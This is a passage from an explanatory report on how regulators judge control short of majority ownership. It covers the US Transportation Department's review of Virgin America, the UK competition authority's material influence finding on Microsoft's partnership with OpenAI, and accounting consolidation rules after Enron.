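The problem with the votes was VAI's own ownership. Under its traditional approach, the Department classifies each company in the chain of ownership as either American or foreign, and a limited partnership with even one foreign partner is foreign. Most of the money in VAI came through Cayman Islands funds and partnerships with foreign members, so VAI and its votes counted as foreign. Virgin America wanted the Department to multiply percentages down the chain instead. If foreigners supply 2 percent of a fund that owns 75 percent of an airline, that method counts 1.5 percent of the airline as foreign, while the traditional approach may count all 75 percent.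 But the Department multiplies percentages only when foreign investors are passive and widely scattered, and the Virgin Group was neither.

### What the Department made of each tie

The Department could have ended its analysis there, but it based its decision mainly on actual control and examined five kinds of ties to the Virgin Group.

**Managers and directors.** Branson had appointed Reid in April 2004, more than a year before the American investors arrived. Virgin America replied that those investors had vetted Reid for ten months and that he answered to their board. The Department accepted that Reid counted as a US citizen but thought he owed his job to Branson. It also gave little weight to VAI's six directors because it had classified VAI as foreign.

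Many of Virgin America's staff had worked for the Virgin Group or for Best Air. The aircraft agreements looked essentially the same as those Best Air had signed in June 2004, and the American investors did not seem able to change them much. In an earlier case about the cargo airline ASTAR, a judge had treated old arrangements as irrelevant, but most of those had ended when ownership changed, while Virgin America's were still in force.

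At the time of the order, the Virgin Group had lent the airline about $131.9 million, and the American investors had put in $10 million. The Department found that the airline could not survive without the loans, and that their terms let the Virgin Group veto certain decisions. The Americans bore little or no risk until the airline received its licence. The Department took this as a sign that the Virgin Group had brought them in to create "an impression of U.S. citizenship".

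The Department put the trademark licence "at the very heart of this matter" because the whole business plan depended on the Virgin name. It did not object to franchises in general and accepted that any brand owner will have some influence over a licensee, but it required the airline to be able to make its own decisions and to exist without the franchise. The licence restricted where Virgin America could fly and which airlines it could share flights with.

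The Virgin Group had consent rights that let it block particular decisions by the airline, its board and VAI. The Department called this "impermissible negative control". The public version of the order leaves out the details, but according to a later filing by Virgin America, dividends had required written consent from shareholders with 80 percent of the votes. A shareholder with 25 percent of the votes, which is within the legal limit, could therefore block a dividend.

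These findings show why the numerical limits were not enough. If every dollar in VAI had been American, Virgin America would have passed the tests on votes, directors and the nationality of its chief executive, but the Virgin Group would still have had the loans, the licence and the vetoes.

### The revised proposal and the conditions

Virgin America disputed most of this in January 2007 but offered extensive changes. Its spokesman had already said it would use the denial as a "roadmap", according to Breaking Travel News' *Regulators shoot down Virgin America*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007), issued on 20 March, tentatively accepted the new plan and added conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007) approved the airline on 18 May. As with a CFIUS mitigation agreement, approval depended on the parties changing their relationship,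 and the licence took effect only once the Department had the signed documents.

| Tie | Required change | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign money in VAI | Hedge funds exclude foreign investors from any part in the airline | Foreign ownership of the American block of votes |
| The Virgin Group's 25% of the votes | Shares go into a voting trust | Use of the votes against the other shareholders |
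| Three of nine voting directors | Two directors, no special voting powers, no right to a seat on the pay committee | Influence over the board, and over managers through their pay |
| Chief executive chosen by Branson | A successor with no Virgin Group history | Personal loyalty to Branson |
| Other managers recruited by the Virgin Group | Approval by the non-Virgin directors | Doubt about whom they answered to |
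| Loan terms | No Virgin Group consent needed for dividends, senior debt, major contracts or a change of business | Vetoes held as a lender |
| Older aircraft agreements | End of the Virgin Group's veto over changes, and proof of amendments | Decisions about the fleet that the new owners could not revisit |
| Brand licence | Freedom to run any service without the Virgin name, and no royalties on it | Control over routes and partners |

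The voting trust is the clearest sign that staying within the numerical limits was not enough, because the stake held in the trust already met them. Under a voting trust, a trustee holds the shares and votes them while the original owner keeps the economic benefit. Virgin America's first draft let the Virgin Group appoint and dismiss the trustee, who had to vote in the group's "best economic interests". The airline's opponents said that such a trustee would simply consult the Virgin Group. ALPA cited a 1990 case, Discovery Airways, in which a similar trust had failed and the Department had revoked that airline's authority.

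The Department agreed in part. It required that the board's American members confirm any appointment or removal of the trustee. Whenever a majority of the directors chosen by the US investors saw a possible conflict of interest, the trustee had to vote the Virgin Group's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders voted theirs.

Ending the brand licence would be such a conflict. VAI could outvote the Virgin Group by 75 to 25 as long as it voted as a block. But if the American investors later held their shares separately and split 60 to 40 in favour of ending the licence, they would cast 45 percent of all votes for the proposal and 30 percent against. The Virgin Group's 25 percent would then defeat it by 55 to 45. If the trustee instead voted the Virgin Group's shares in the same 60 to 40 ratio, the proposal would pass by 60 to 40. On matters without a conflict, the trustee could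 still vote for the Virgin Group's benefit.

Reid's removal was the only condition Virgin America refused to accept. The airline argued that the other changes had made his departure unnecessary, and asked that he be allowed to stay at least a year if he had to go. The Department had proposed that he leave after three months and then consult for up to six. It eventually gave him six months, followed by up to three as a consultant, which kept the maximum at nine months.

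### The ties that survived

The Department allowed the airline to remain dependent on the Virgin Group. By January 2007 the Virgin Group had supplied about $233 million of the airline's $243 million. Virgin America planned to repay $171 million of its loans before flying, and the American investors' total commitment was to rise to $118.9 million. The Department accepted the size of the debt once the vetoes were gone. Like the Federal Reserve, it thought ordinary loan covenants could give a lender too much influence in this setting. But a company that may need another loan has reason to please its lender even if the contract gives the lender no veto. To address this, the Department required advance notice of any new loans from the Virgin Group.

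The American investors also kept a right to sell their original shares back to the Virgin Group in certain circumstances, with 8 percent interest. American Airlines argued that investors protected from losses were not really owners. The Department replied that the right reduced their risk without eliminating it, and that the American investors decided whether to use it. In the earlier cases American Airlines cited, foreign investors had held the power to buy or sell. The distinction is fair, although investors who can get their money back have less reason to stand up to the Virgin Group.

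The licence is harder to judge. US Airways pointed out that Virgin America existed to bring the Virgin brand to the United States, so the freedom to fly under another name was of little practical use. Delta said the airline would have to build almost a new company to use that freedom. The Department thought the freedom was real, and strengthened it by removing the royalties on unbranded flights. That made leaving the brand possible, but it would still have been very expensive, and Virgin America's day-to-day dependence on the name hardly changed.

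### Is a test without thresholds fair?

Virgin America had a good case that the test was unpredictable. Its hedge-fund investors said they had designed their investment around the Department's earlier decision on Hawaiian Airlines, but then learned that the decision did not apply. The Department tentatively denied the application more than a year after it was filed. It also described the numerical failure imprecisely, as one of "total equity" in its summary and of "voting equity" in its analysis. The public order omits the licence and loan terms that counted most against the airline, so later applicants could learn only part of what to avoid.

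Rival airlines had an interest in the outcome. Virgin America accused them of using delay to keep out a competitor, and they did repeatedly ask for more documents and more time. US Airways also wanted the Department to consider American carriers' limited access to London's Heathrow Airport, which had little to do with who controlled Virgin America.

But the opponents found real defects. The Department agreed with their objections to the trustee, the royalties and the hedge funds' use of a tax-law definition of "U.S. person" that differs from citizenship under aviation law. It rejected their main request, to refuse the licence. Their lobbying probably made the process slower and the conditions stricter, but the record doesn't show that it decided the result.

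The best argument for the test is that it identified vetoes, loan terms and licence restrictions that a check of votes and citizenship would have missed. The Department could point to specific documents for those powers, but its case against Reid was weaker. It cited Branson's choice of him in 2004 but, at least in its public orders, no later decision that Reid made on Branson's behalf. The concern was reasonable, since the Sixth Circuit had relied on similar history in *Detroit Edison*, but the Department never explained well why Reid had to leave after so much else had changed.

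The Department could have published a list of the vetoes and licence terms it normally refuses, much as the Federal Reserve later did with limiting contractual rights, and still examined unusual cases as a whole. Applicants could then have fixed the obvious problems before filing.

### The standard since 2007

In May 2006, before it ruled on Virgin America, the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed a looser interpretation of actual control. The change would have allowed foreign investors more influence over an airline, while US citizens kept full control over safety, security and the airline's contribution to military airlift. Congress objected and the Department withdrew the proposal, so it judged Virgin America under the old approach.

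CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010) reports that the Department reviewed the airline again when the airline planned a new ownership structure, and found that it was still under the actual control of US citizens. A company announcement reposted on a pilots' forum under the title *Virgin America* adds that the Department reviews any proposed change affecting more than 10 percent of a US airline's voting stock. The question of control lost its importance for Virgin America in 2016, when the parent company of Alaska Airlines agreed to buy it, as the FAA's *Alaska Airlines-Virgin America* records.

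The test was therefore still in use in 2010, and there is no clear sign that Congress or the Department has replaced it since. It is less certain how strictly the Department now applies it, because the Department can apply a test of all the circumstances more loosely or tightly from one decision to the next without changing its wording.

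## Microsoft and OpenAI: the United Kingdom's material influence test

UK merger law can treat two companies as merged once one gains enough influence over the other's commercial decisions, even if it holds very few votes. In March 2025 the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided that Microsoft had held this kind of influence over OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019 but did not control it. Because Microsoft's influence had not become control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

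### Three levels of control

Under section 26 of the Enterprise Act 2002, in *Part 3 Mergers*, the regulator may treat a person as having control of a company if that person is able to control its policy, or "materially to influence" it, without having a controlling interest. The official notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002) distinguish three levels of control, and the CMA's guidance, last revised in December 2025, explains how to recognise them.

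| Level | What the holder can do | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Influence the target's commercial policy | More than 25% of the votes, or less combined with board seats, vetoes or dependence |
| De facto control | Determine that policy without a majority of the votes | More than half of the votes actually cast at meetings |
| Controlling interest | Outvote all the other shareholders together | More than 50% of all votes |

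Commercial policy includes the target's strategy, budget, business plans, major investments and choice of senior managers. A holder can have material influence even if it has no say in daily operations and has never used its influence. The Sixth Circuit took the same view of "latent power" in *Detroit Edison*.

Each move to a higher level of control can count as a new merger. If the Orrell Group buys Tarn Instruments in stages, the CMA could in principle investigate three times: when Orrell gains material influence, when it becomes able to determine Tarn's policy, and when it passes half of the votes. Without this rule, Orrell could get a small stake cleared and later take over Tarn without another review. But material influence covers a wide range, and a holder can move from the bottom to the top of it without creating a new merger.

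The CMA also needs more than influence before it can act. The target's UK turnover must exceed £100 million, or the two companies must together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK, with the merger adding to that share. A third test applies to companies that are already very large. If the merger has already happened, the CMA generally has four months after the main facts become public to refer it for an in-depth investigation. Once the CMA has established that it can review a merger, it assesses the main question of whether the merger substantially reduces competition. Like CFIUS's covered-investment test, the material influence test determines which deals the regulator may examine.

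### The factors in the guidance

The CMA first looks at shareholdings. UK companies need a special resolution for some important decisions, which requires at least 75 percent of the votes cast. A shareholder with more than 25 percent can therefore block these decisions, which is likely to give it material influence if they include raising money for a new venture or selling major assets. This applies even if one other person owns all the remaining shares.

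When a shareholding is below 25 percent, the CMA usually needs more than the shareholding to find material influence, and it has rarely found it below 15 percent. Under the law before 2002, according to the notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the authorities treated a 15 percent stake, or the power to appoint one director, as enough. The CMA now thinks one director or board observer is unlikely to be enough alone. It does count a right to appoint directors, even if the holder has never used it.

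Some factors are less formal. Other shareholders may follow a holder that knows the industry well. The target's managers may also drop a plan because they expect the holder to object, and the CMA can count this even if the holder has done nothing.

Finally, the CMA considers whether the target depends on the holder. A lender might threaten to withdraw its loans unless the target changes its strategy. The target might rely so heavily on one investor's money that the investor gains influence through regular meetings with the target's managers. A supplier might provide an important input that the target can't readily buy elsewhere, or have a contractual right to approve the target's products and partnerships.

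The guidance cites a 2013 tribunal decision about Eurotunnel, under which economic dependence, exclusivity or a close relationship counts towards material influence only if it lets the holder influence strategic decisions. The guidance adds that ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as certain rights to information or to sell their shares, are unlikely to confer material influence.

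### BSkyB and ITV

The best-known case on material influence concerns British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), a satellite television company. In November 2006, BSkyB paid £940 million for 17.9 percent of ITV, the UK's largest commercial broadcaster, about a week after the cable company that became Virgin Media proposed to buy ITV.

BSkyB held 17.9 percent of ITV's shares and had no seat on its board. Blocking a special resolution takes more than 25 percent of the votes cast, so BSkyB could block one alone whenever the holders of less than 71.6 percent of the shares voted (17.9 ÷ 0.25). The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that a stake of this size would have been enough to block a special resolution at four of ITV's five previous general meetings. It also relied on BSkyB's standing in the industry and on the minutes of a BSkyB board meeting, which it read as showing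 that BSkyB expected the stake to stop Virgin's bid.

BSkyB challenged these findings with reports predicting higher turnout, and pointed out that its shares had been only 24.9 percent of the votes at the one meeting held since the purchase. In *British Sky Broadcasting Group plc v The Competition Commission* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that the Commission was entitled to give more weight to several past meetings than to one recent one. The Tribunal was reviewing whether the finding was rational, not deciding the question afresh. The Commission's reasoning seems sound, though such a finding can depend heavily on the turnout forecast, since the stake gives a veto at 71 percent turnout but not at 72.

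The government ordered BSkyB to reduce its stake in ITV to below 7.5 percent and to stay off ITV's board. With 7.5 percent, BSkyB could block a resolution alone only if turnout fell below 30 percent. BSkyB had offered instead to put its shares in an independent voting trust, similar to the one US regulators had accepted for Virgin America a few months earlier. The Secretary of State for Business, Enterprise & Regulatory Reform rejected the offer (*Final decisions by the Secretary of State*, 2008) because BSkyB would still have had a 17.9 percent economic interest and could have affected a takeover of ITV by choosing whether to sell.

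The same decision treated influence over ITV's strategy separately from influence over its news. The Commission had found that ITV's journalists were unlikely to favour BSkyB, because they had a strong culture of editorial independence and a separate company produced the news. BSkyB could therefore have material influence over ITV but almost none over its news. The Court of Appeal left the outcome in place in 2010, and BSkyB soon sold part of its stake, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

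### Why 2019 mattered

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dates Microsoft's material influence to July 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The CMA based this finding on the size of the investment, Microsoft's supply of computing to OpenAI and the companies' close working relationship. Microsoft agreed that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since then. OpenAI had at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control.

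The concession probably did Microsoft little harm in this case, because admitting that it had influence in 2019 placed the first step years outside the four-month limit. But it was a disadvantage in a 2024 decision about Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI company Inflection, where the CMA treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's own activities because of the 2019 investment.

The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing another $10 billion, and the CMA again decided not to act because it thought the level of control had not changed. By the time the CMA opened a case in December 2023, it could review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control.

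### Investment and governance

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and more in October 2024, which made it the largest investor. But it had few formal powers. A nonprofit organisation controlled OpenAI's for-profit company through a managing entity it owned, and Microsoft could vote on little more than typical investor protections. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft never used it and did not keep it in 2023.

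OpenAI also capped its investors' profits at a multiple of what they invested, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. If the multiple were ten, an investor could get at most $10 billion from a $1 billion investment. The right to profits did not itself give investors any say in the company.

The CMA looked for influence outside these formal rights. It read internal documents from both companies and found regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers. It also found instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published decision omits most details to protect commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can't judge how serious these instances were.

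One footnote concerns OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional company. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain influence on other matters. The CMA classified the right as a type of financial investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Lists of harmless rights can therefore mislead, because a veto designed to protect an investment can become a bargaining tool when the target badly needs the holder's consent.

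Microsoft's position had weakened by 2025. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to the nonprofit's board meetings, but it gave this up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money after October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft itself, and arranged a credit facility with a group of banks.

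### The events of November 2023

The CMA opened its case because of what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board did not consult Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and stepped down. Microsoft publicly promised jobs to anyone who came. On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

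The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. The episode looked like control because the board reversed its decision within four days, although Microsoft had no vote on it. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But it found that OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition, that Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board, and that Microsoft was consulted about the new directors only through Altman.

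This reasoning distinguishes a necessary contribution from a sufficient one. If Altman's return required both the staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's job offers, neither party could have brought it about alone, and a party that needs others to cooperate does not determine the result. The distinction is sound, but the staff's threat was credible largely because Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so the two contributions were not independent. The CMA's finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI is probably right for this episode, since Microsoft couldn't prevent the dismissal. The finding is weaker evidence about what Microsoft could achieve when the staff agreed with it.

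### Dependence on computing

Training and running large AI models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and for several years OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft. The CMA treated this dependence as a possible source of control in its own right. In a May 2024 decision on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, it had already identified computing agreements as a potential source of influence.

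The arrangement gave Microsoft leverage in two ways. OpenAI's demand for computing grew quickly, so Microsoft could hold up its work by delaying or refusing supply. OpenAI also had to host its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which made it harder to work with some businesses that used other clouds. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's control of computing was a means "to exert significant pressure on OpenAI".

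On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms for supplying OpenAI with computing. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal on most new capacity, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on computing for OpenAI. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Azure.

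The change mattered because the CMA judged the partnership in its current form. It cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing as a particular reason for finding no control. It still thought Microsoft could use computing to exert a high degree of influence. The decision suggests that the case for finding de facto control was stronger before January 2025, but it does not establish that Microsoft had such control then.

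The companies therefore changed an important piece of evidence while the regulator was still examining it. G42 and Cerebras similarly switched to nonvoting shares during a CFIUS review. Changing terms during a review isn't improper, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial need for more computing. If the threat of a merger investigation helped persuade Microsoft to loosen its terms, it may have achieved something without a finding against anyone, but the public evidence doesn't show whether this happened.

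### Intellectual property and deals with other companies

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, and the two companies shared revenue from it. The agreements also restricted how each company could commercialise the technology, in some cases by requiring consent.

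The CMA tested these terms against actual deals. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product with OpenAI's ordinary API instead. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices. That deal went ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

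OpenAI also showed signs of independence. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's business customers, in August 2023, and had later connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's storage service. OpenAI also decided for itself which models to develop.

Apple's deal is weak evidence of OpenAI's independence because Microsoft apparently didn't mind it. ChatGPT Enterprise is much better evidence because it competed with Microsoft for customers. The failed collaboration might reflect Microsoft's influence or a change of plan, and the published text does not show which.

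### Why the CMA did not find control

The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but not enough to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It cited cases in which OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by seeking other sources of computing, bringing in new investors and pursuing deals with third parties.

This is a reasonable way to apply the test, because disagreements show more about control than decisions where both sides want the same thing. The new investors and competing products are stronger evidence than the extra computing capacity, which OpenAI could build only after Microsoft granted waivers. Obtaining the waivers showed bargaining power, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission to reduce its dependence.

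The companies' own statements were uncertain evidence of Microsoft's influence. OpenAI first emphasised its independence, but by September 2024, when it wanted to renegotiate its arrangements, it was telling the CMA how Microsoft could exert influence over five critical inputs. Both accounts served OpenAI's interests at the time, which is a good reason for a regulator to rely on internal documents and past conduct.

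The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, wrote that the outcome should not be read as a "clean bill of health", as DIGIT reported.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA closed two cases about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024, for different reasons. In September it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Only the Google decision is evidence about influence, because the Amazon case would have ended the same way even if Amazon had been able to dictate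 Anthropic's strategy.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, examined all three partnerships in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It had used its legal powers to obtain information from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The report describes a range of terms but does not decide whether any of them gave control or broke the law.

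According to the FTC's staff, the cloud companies received substantial equity and some rights to a share of revenue. They also received rights to be consulted, to control certain matters and to exclusivity, which varied in strength between partnerships. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $700 million of it on that company's computing, most of the money returns to the investor as revenue. The developer also builds its systems around the investor's chips and software, so switching to another provider becomes more expensive each year.

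FTC staff were concerned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. These concerns overlap with the CMA's, but the FTC report focuses more on what the investor learns. Under the UK test, information matters mainly when it helps the holder influence the target's decisions.

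### The partnership after the decision

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Azure until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The agreement also extended Microsoft's intellectual property rights to 2032.

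A shareholder with 27 percent of a UK company can normally block special resolutions. But OpenAI is a Delaware company, and its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors. The CMA's guidance requires it to consider such arrangements and the governing law instead of applying the percentage mechanically. Even ordinary blocking power would not have created a new merger, because Microsoft already had material influence. The CMA would again have had to find de facto control, and by then OpenAI was freer to buy its computing elsewhere.

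### Did the review take too long?

The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023 and announced its decision on 5 March 2025, almost 15 months later. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry began only on 4 March, one day before it ended. The law normally gives the CMA 40 working days for a first-stage investigation, but that period starts only when the CMA confirms that it has either enough information or a complete notice from the companies.

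Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* criticised the CMA's announcement for not making clear why a case mainly about jurisdiction had taken so long. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) described "months of uncertainty" for the companies. Other investors face uncertainty too. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) argues that it is often difficult to be sure a minority investment falls outside the CMA's reach, even when the buyer expects no meaningful influence over management.

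The CMA replied in its full decision that there is no clear line between material influence and de facto control, so it had to study how the partnership worked in practice. It had to read large volumes of internal documents while the companies were changing the partnership's terms, as recently as January 2025. Macfarlanes acknowledged that the full decision explained much of the delay.

The reply explains the amount of work more persuasively than the absence of a deadline. A regulator that waits for a changing relationship to settle may wait indefinitely, and the companies can't know which version of their contract it will judge. If the regulator had assessed the facts as of a fixed date, and opened a new case if the terms later changed, everyone would have had more certainty. It might also have reached a different answer, because a cut-off in 2024 would have left out the new computing terms.

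Other critics suspected that the CMA had been too lenient. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports their argument that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have influenced the outcome. The timing fits that suspicion, but the decision also rests on actual contract changes and outside funding. Because of the redactions, nobody outside the case can check how the CMA weighed the evidence against its decision.

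### Reform of the test

The CMA revised its guidance in 2025. According to its *Summary of responses*, companies and their advisers generally welcomed the CMA's confirmation that a stake below 25 percent is unlikely to give material influence without other factors. Some had suggested more definitive tests, such as fixed thresholds. The revised guidance cites the OpenAI decision as an example of how financial dependence, computing agreements and intellectual property rights can create influence.

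The government proposed to go further on 20 January 2026. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* reports that the government wants to replace the open-ended test with a closed list of factors for both material influence and de facto control, and would introduce the legislation when Parliament has time. The consultation ran until 31 March. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* adds that ministers could amend the criteria later. Until such a law takes effect, the existing test and guidance continue to apply.

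A closed list would stop the CMA from relying on a new kind of influence, which the current guidance allows in exceptional cases. It would not necessarily make outcomes easier to predict. Davis Polk's *Major changes to UK merger control proposed* points out that the factors would stay the same and are broad enough to catch most deals. Microsoft's funding, computing contracts and consent rights would all fit the existing categories, so the CMA would probably have faced the same question about OpenAI and read the same documents.

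## Accounting rules: control through contracts alone

Microsoft influenced OpenAI through funding and contracts while holding few formal powers. Accounting rules cover a more extreme case, in which one company controls another without holding any of its votes or shares. The controlling company must then report the other's assets and debts as its own.

### What consolidation does

Consolidation combines the accounts of a parent company and everything it controls, as if they were one business. Suppose the Orrell Group owes $100 million and controls a company that owes $60 million. Orrell's consolidated accounts show $160 million of debt, less anything the two owe each other. This is true even if outsiders own part of the second company. If Orrell does not control the company, its accounts leave out the $60 million, and Orrell looks safer to its lenders. Consolidation does not make Orrell legally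 responsible for the other company's debt.

The usual condition for consolidation is owning more than half of the voting shares, according to a 2015 update from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards. This condition suits an ordinary company, whose shareholders choose the board and bear the first losses, but it works poorly for a special purpose entity. A sponsor sets up this kind of company or partnership for one narrow task, such as holding a pool of loans, and its founding contracts may settle almost everything in advance, leaving the voters little to decide.

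### Enron and the 3 percent rule

Before 2003, a company could leave a special purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of its assets, and kept that money at risk. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes these conditions for the board of the energy company Enron. Under them, an outsider's $3 million could keep $97 million of debt off the company's balance sheet.

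Enron and a Californian pension fund jointly controlled a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy the pension fund out and needed a new partner to keep JEDI off its books. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form an entity called Chewco, but they found no outside investor and financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Chewco therefore failed the 3 percent rule, but Enron still left both entities out of its accounts.

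Enron corrected this in November 2001, along with a similar error about another partnership. The corrections added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000, and took $248 million off its 1999 profit of $893 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

Chewco broke the rule, but a sponsor could also hide a lot while following it. In a 2005 report, SEC staff wrote that in the worst cases "most objective observers would have concluded" that the sponsor was in control. The independent investor had the votes but could not change what the entity did. The staff also cited a court-appointed examiner's estimate that, without its structured deals and aggressive accounting, Enron would have reported $22.1 billion of debt for 2000 instead of $10.2 billion.

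Counting votes also failed to show who bore the risk. One entity promised to pay Enron if Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, lost value. But the entity would have had to pay mainly with Enron's own stock, so Enron never escaped the risk of loss, as Powers and colleagues explain.

### The changes of 2003 and 2009

FASB responded in 2003 with rules for what it called variable interest entities, in which votes are a poor guide to control. Whoever bore most of an entity's expected losses, or stood to receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it. If those were different parties, the one bearing the losses had to consolidate. The idea was that a party with that much at stake had probably arranged to control the entity.

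Companies could plan around the majority threshold. A sponsor with 60 percent of the expected losses could sell a quarter of its position, keep 45 percent, and still run the entity. The SEC staff found that a number of companies had restructured their arrangements before the rules took effect. In some cases the sponsor seemed to give up real power or risk, which made its new accounts accurate, but in others the changes may have had less substance. Of 200 companies in the staff's sample, 45 consolidated at least one variable interest entity. The staff could not tell whether the rules had brought many more special purpose entities into companies' accounts.

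FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) replaced the majority test with one based on power. PwC (2014) describes the new definition of control as combining power over the most significant activities with potentially significant economic exposure.

### The present US test

Under the US accounting rules in ASC 810, a company first determines whether the target is a variable interest entity. The target qualifies if its owners have put in too little money for it to operate without further support from someone who will bear losses. It also qualifies if the owners as a group lack power over its main activities, the duty to absorb its losses, or the right to its profits. Vehicles that hold pools of loans generally qualify because they have little or no true equity (Deloitte's *Appendix E — Industry-Specific Guidance*).

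A company must then consolidate the entity if it has both of these:

- **Power:** it can direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance.
- **Exposure:** it must absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

A firm can have this power without currently using it. FASB gives the example of an entity that holds $100 of commercial mortgages. One firm collects the payments. Another, called the special servicer, takes over only when a borrower falls behind, and it also owns the $6 of equity that absorbs the first losses. Defaults affect the entity's results most, so the special servicer has the power even while every borrower is paying on time.

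At most one company can meet both conditions. If two unrelated companies must agree on every important decision, neither consolidates the entity. The Federal Reserve's rule, by contrast, allows a bank to have several controllers.

### The three elements of IFRS 10

IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, applies one definition of control to ordinary companies and special purpose entities. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) sets out a version of the standard in which an investor controls an entity when it has power over the entity, has exposure or rights to variable returns from it, and can use the power to affect those returns. The third element is needed to connect the other two because someone might run an entity for other people and separately own a little of its debt, without using their power mainly in their own interests.

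Power means a current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect returns. In the standard's examples, whether an investor has power depends heavily on the other shareholders, who matter little under the Federal Reserve's tiers. An investor with 48 percent of the votes has power if thousands of others hold no more than 1 percent each and have no arrangement to act together. An investor with 45 percent does not have power if two others hold 26 percent each, because those two can outvote it. An investor with 40 percent has power if a shareholder agreement lets it appoint, dismiss and set the pay of the managers, even if it has never used those rights.

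IFRS 10 also lists forms of dependence that may point to power, including reliance on the investor for funding, critical technology, licences or specialised staff. Dependence alone is not enough. For example, a main customer does not have power over a supplier just because losing the contract would ruin the supplier. Protective rights, such as a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment or a minority investor's right to approve unusually large spending, do not give power either. The Federal Reserve, however, could treat such a spending veto as a limiting contractual right.

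### A sponsor with no votes

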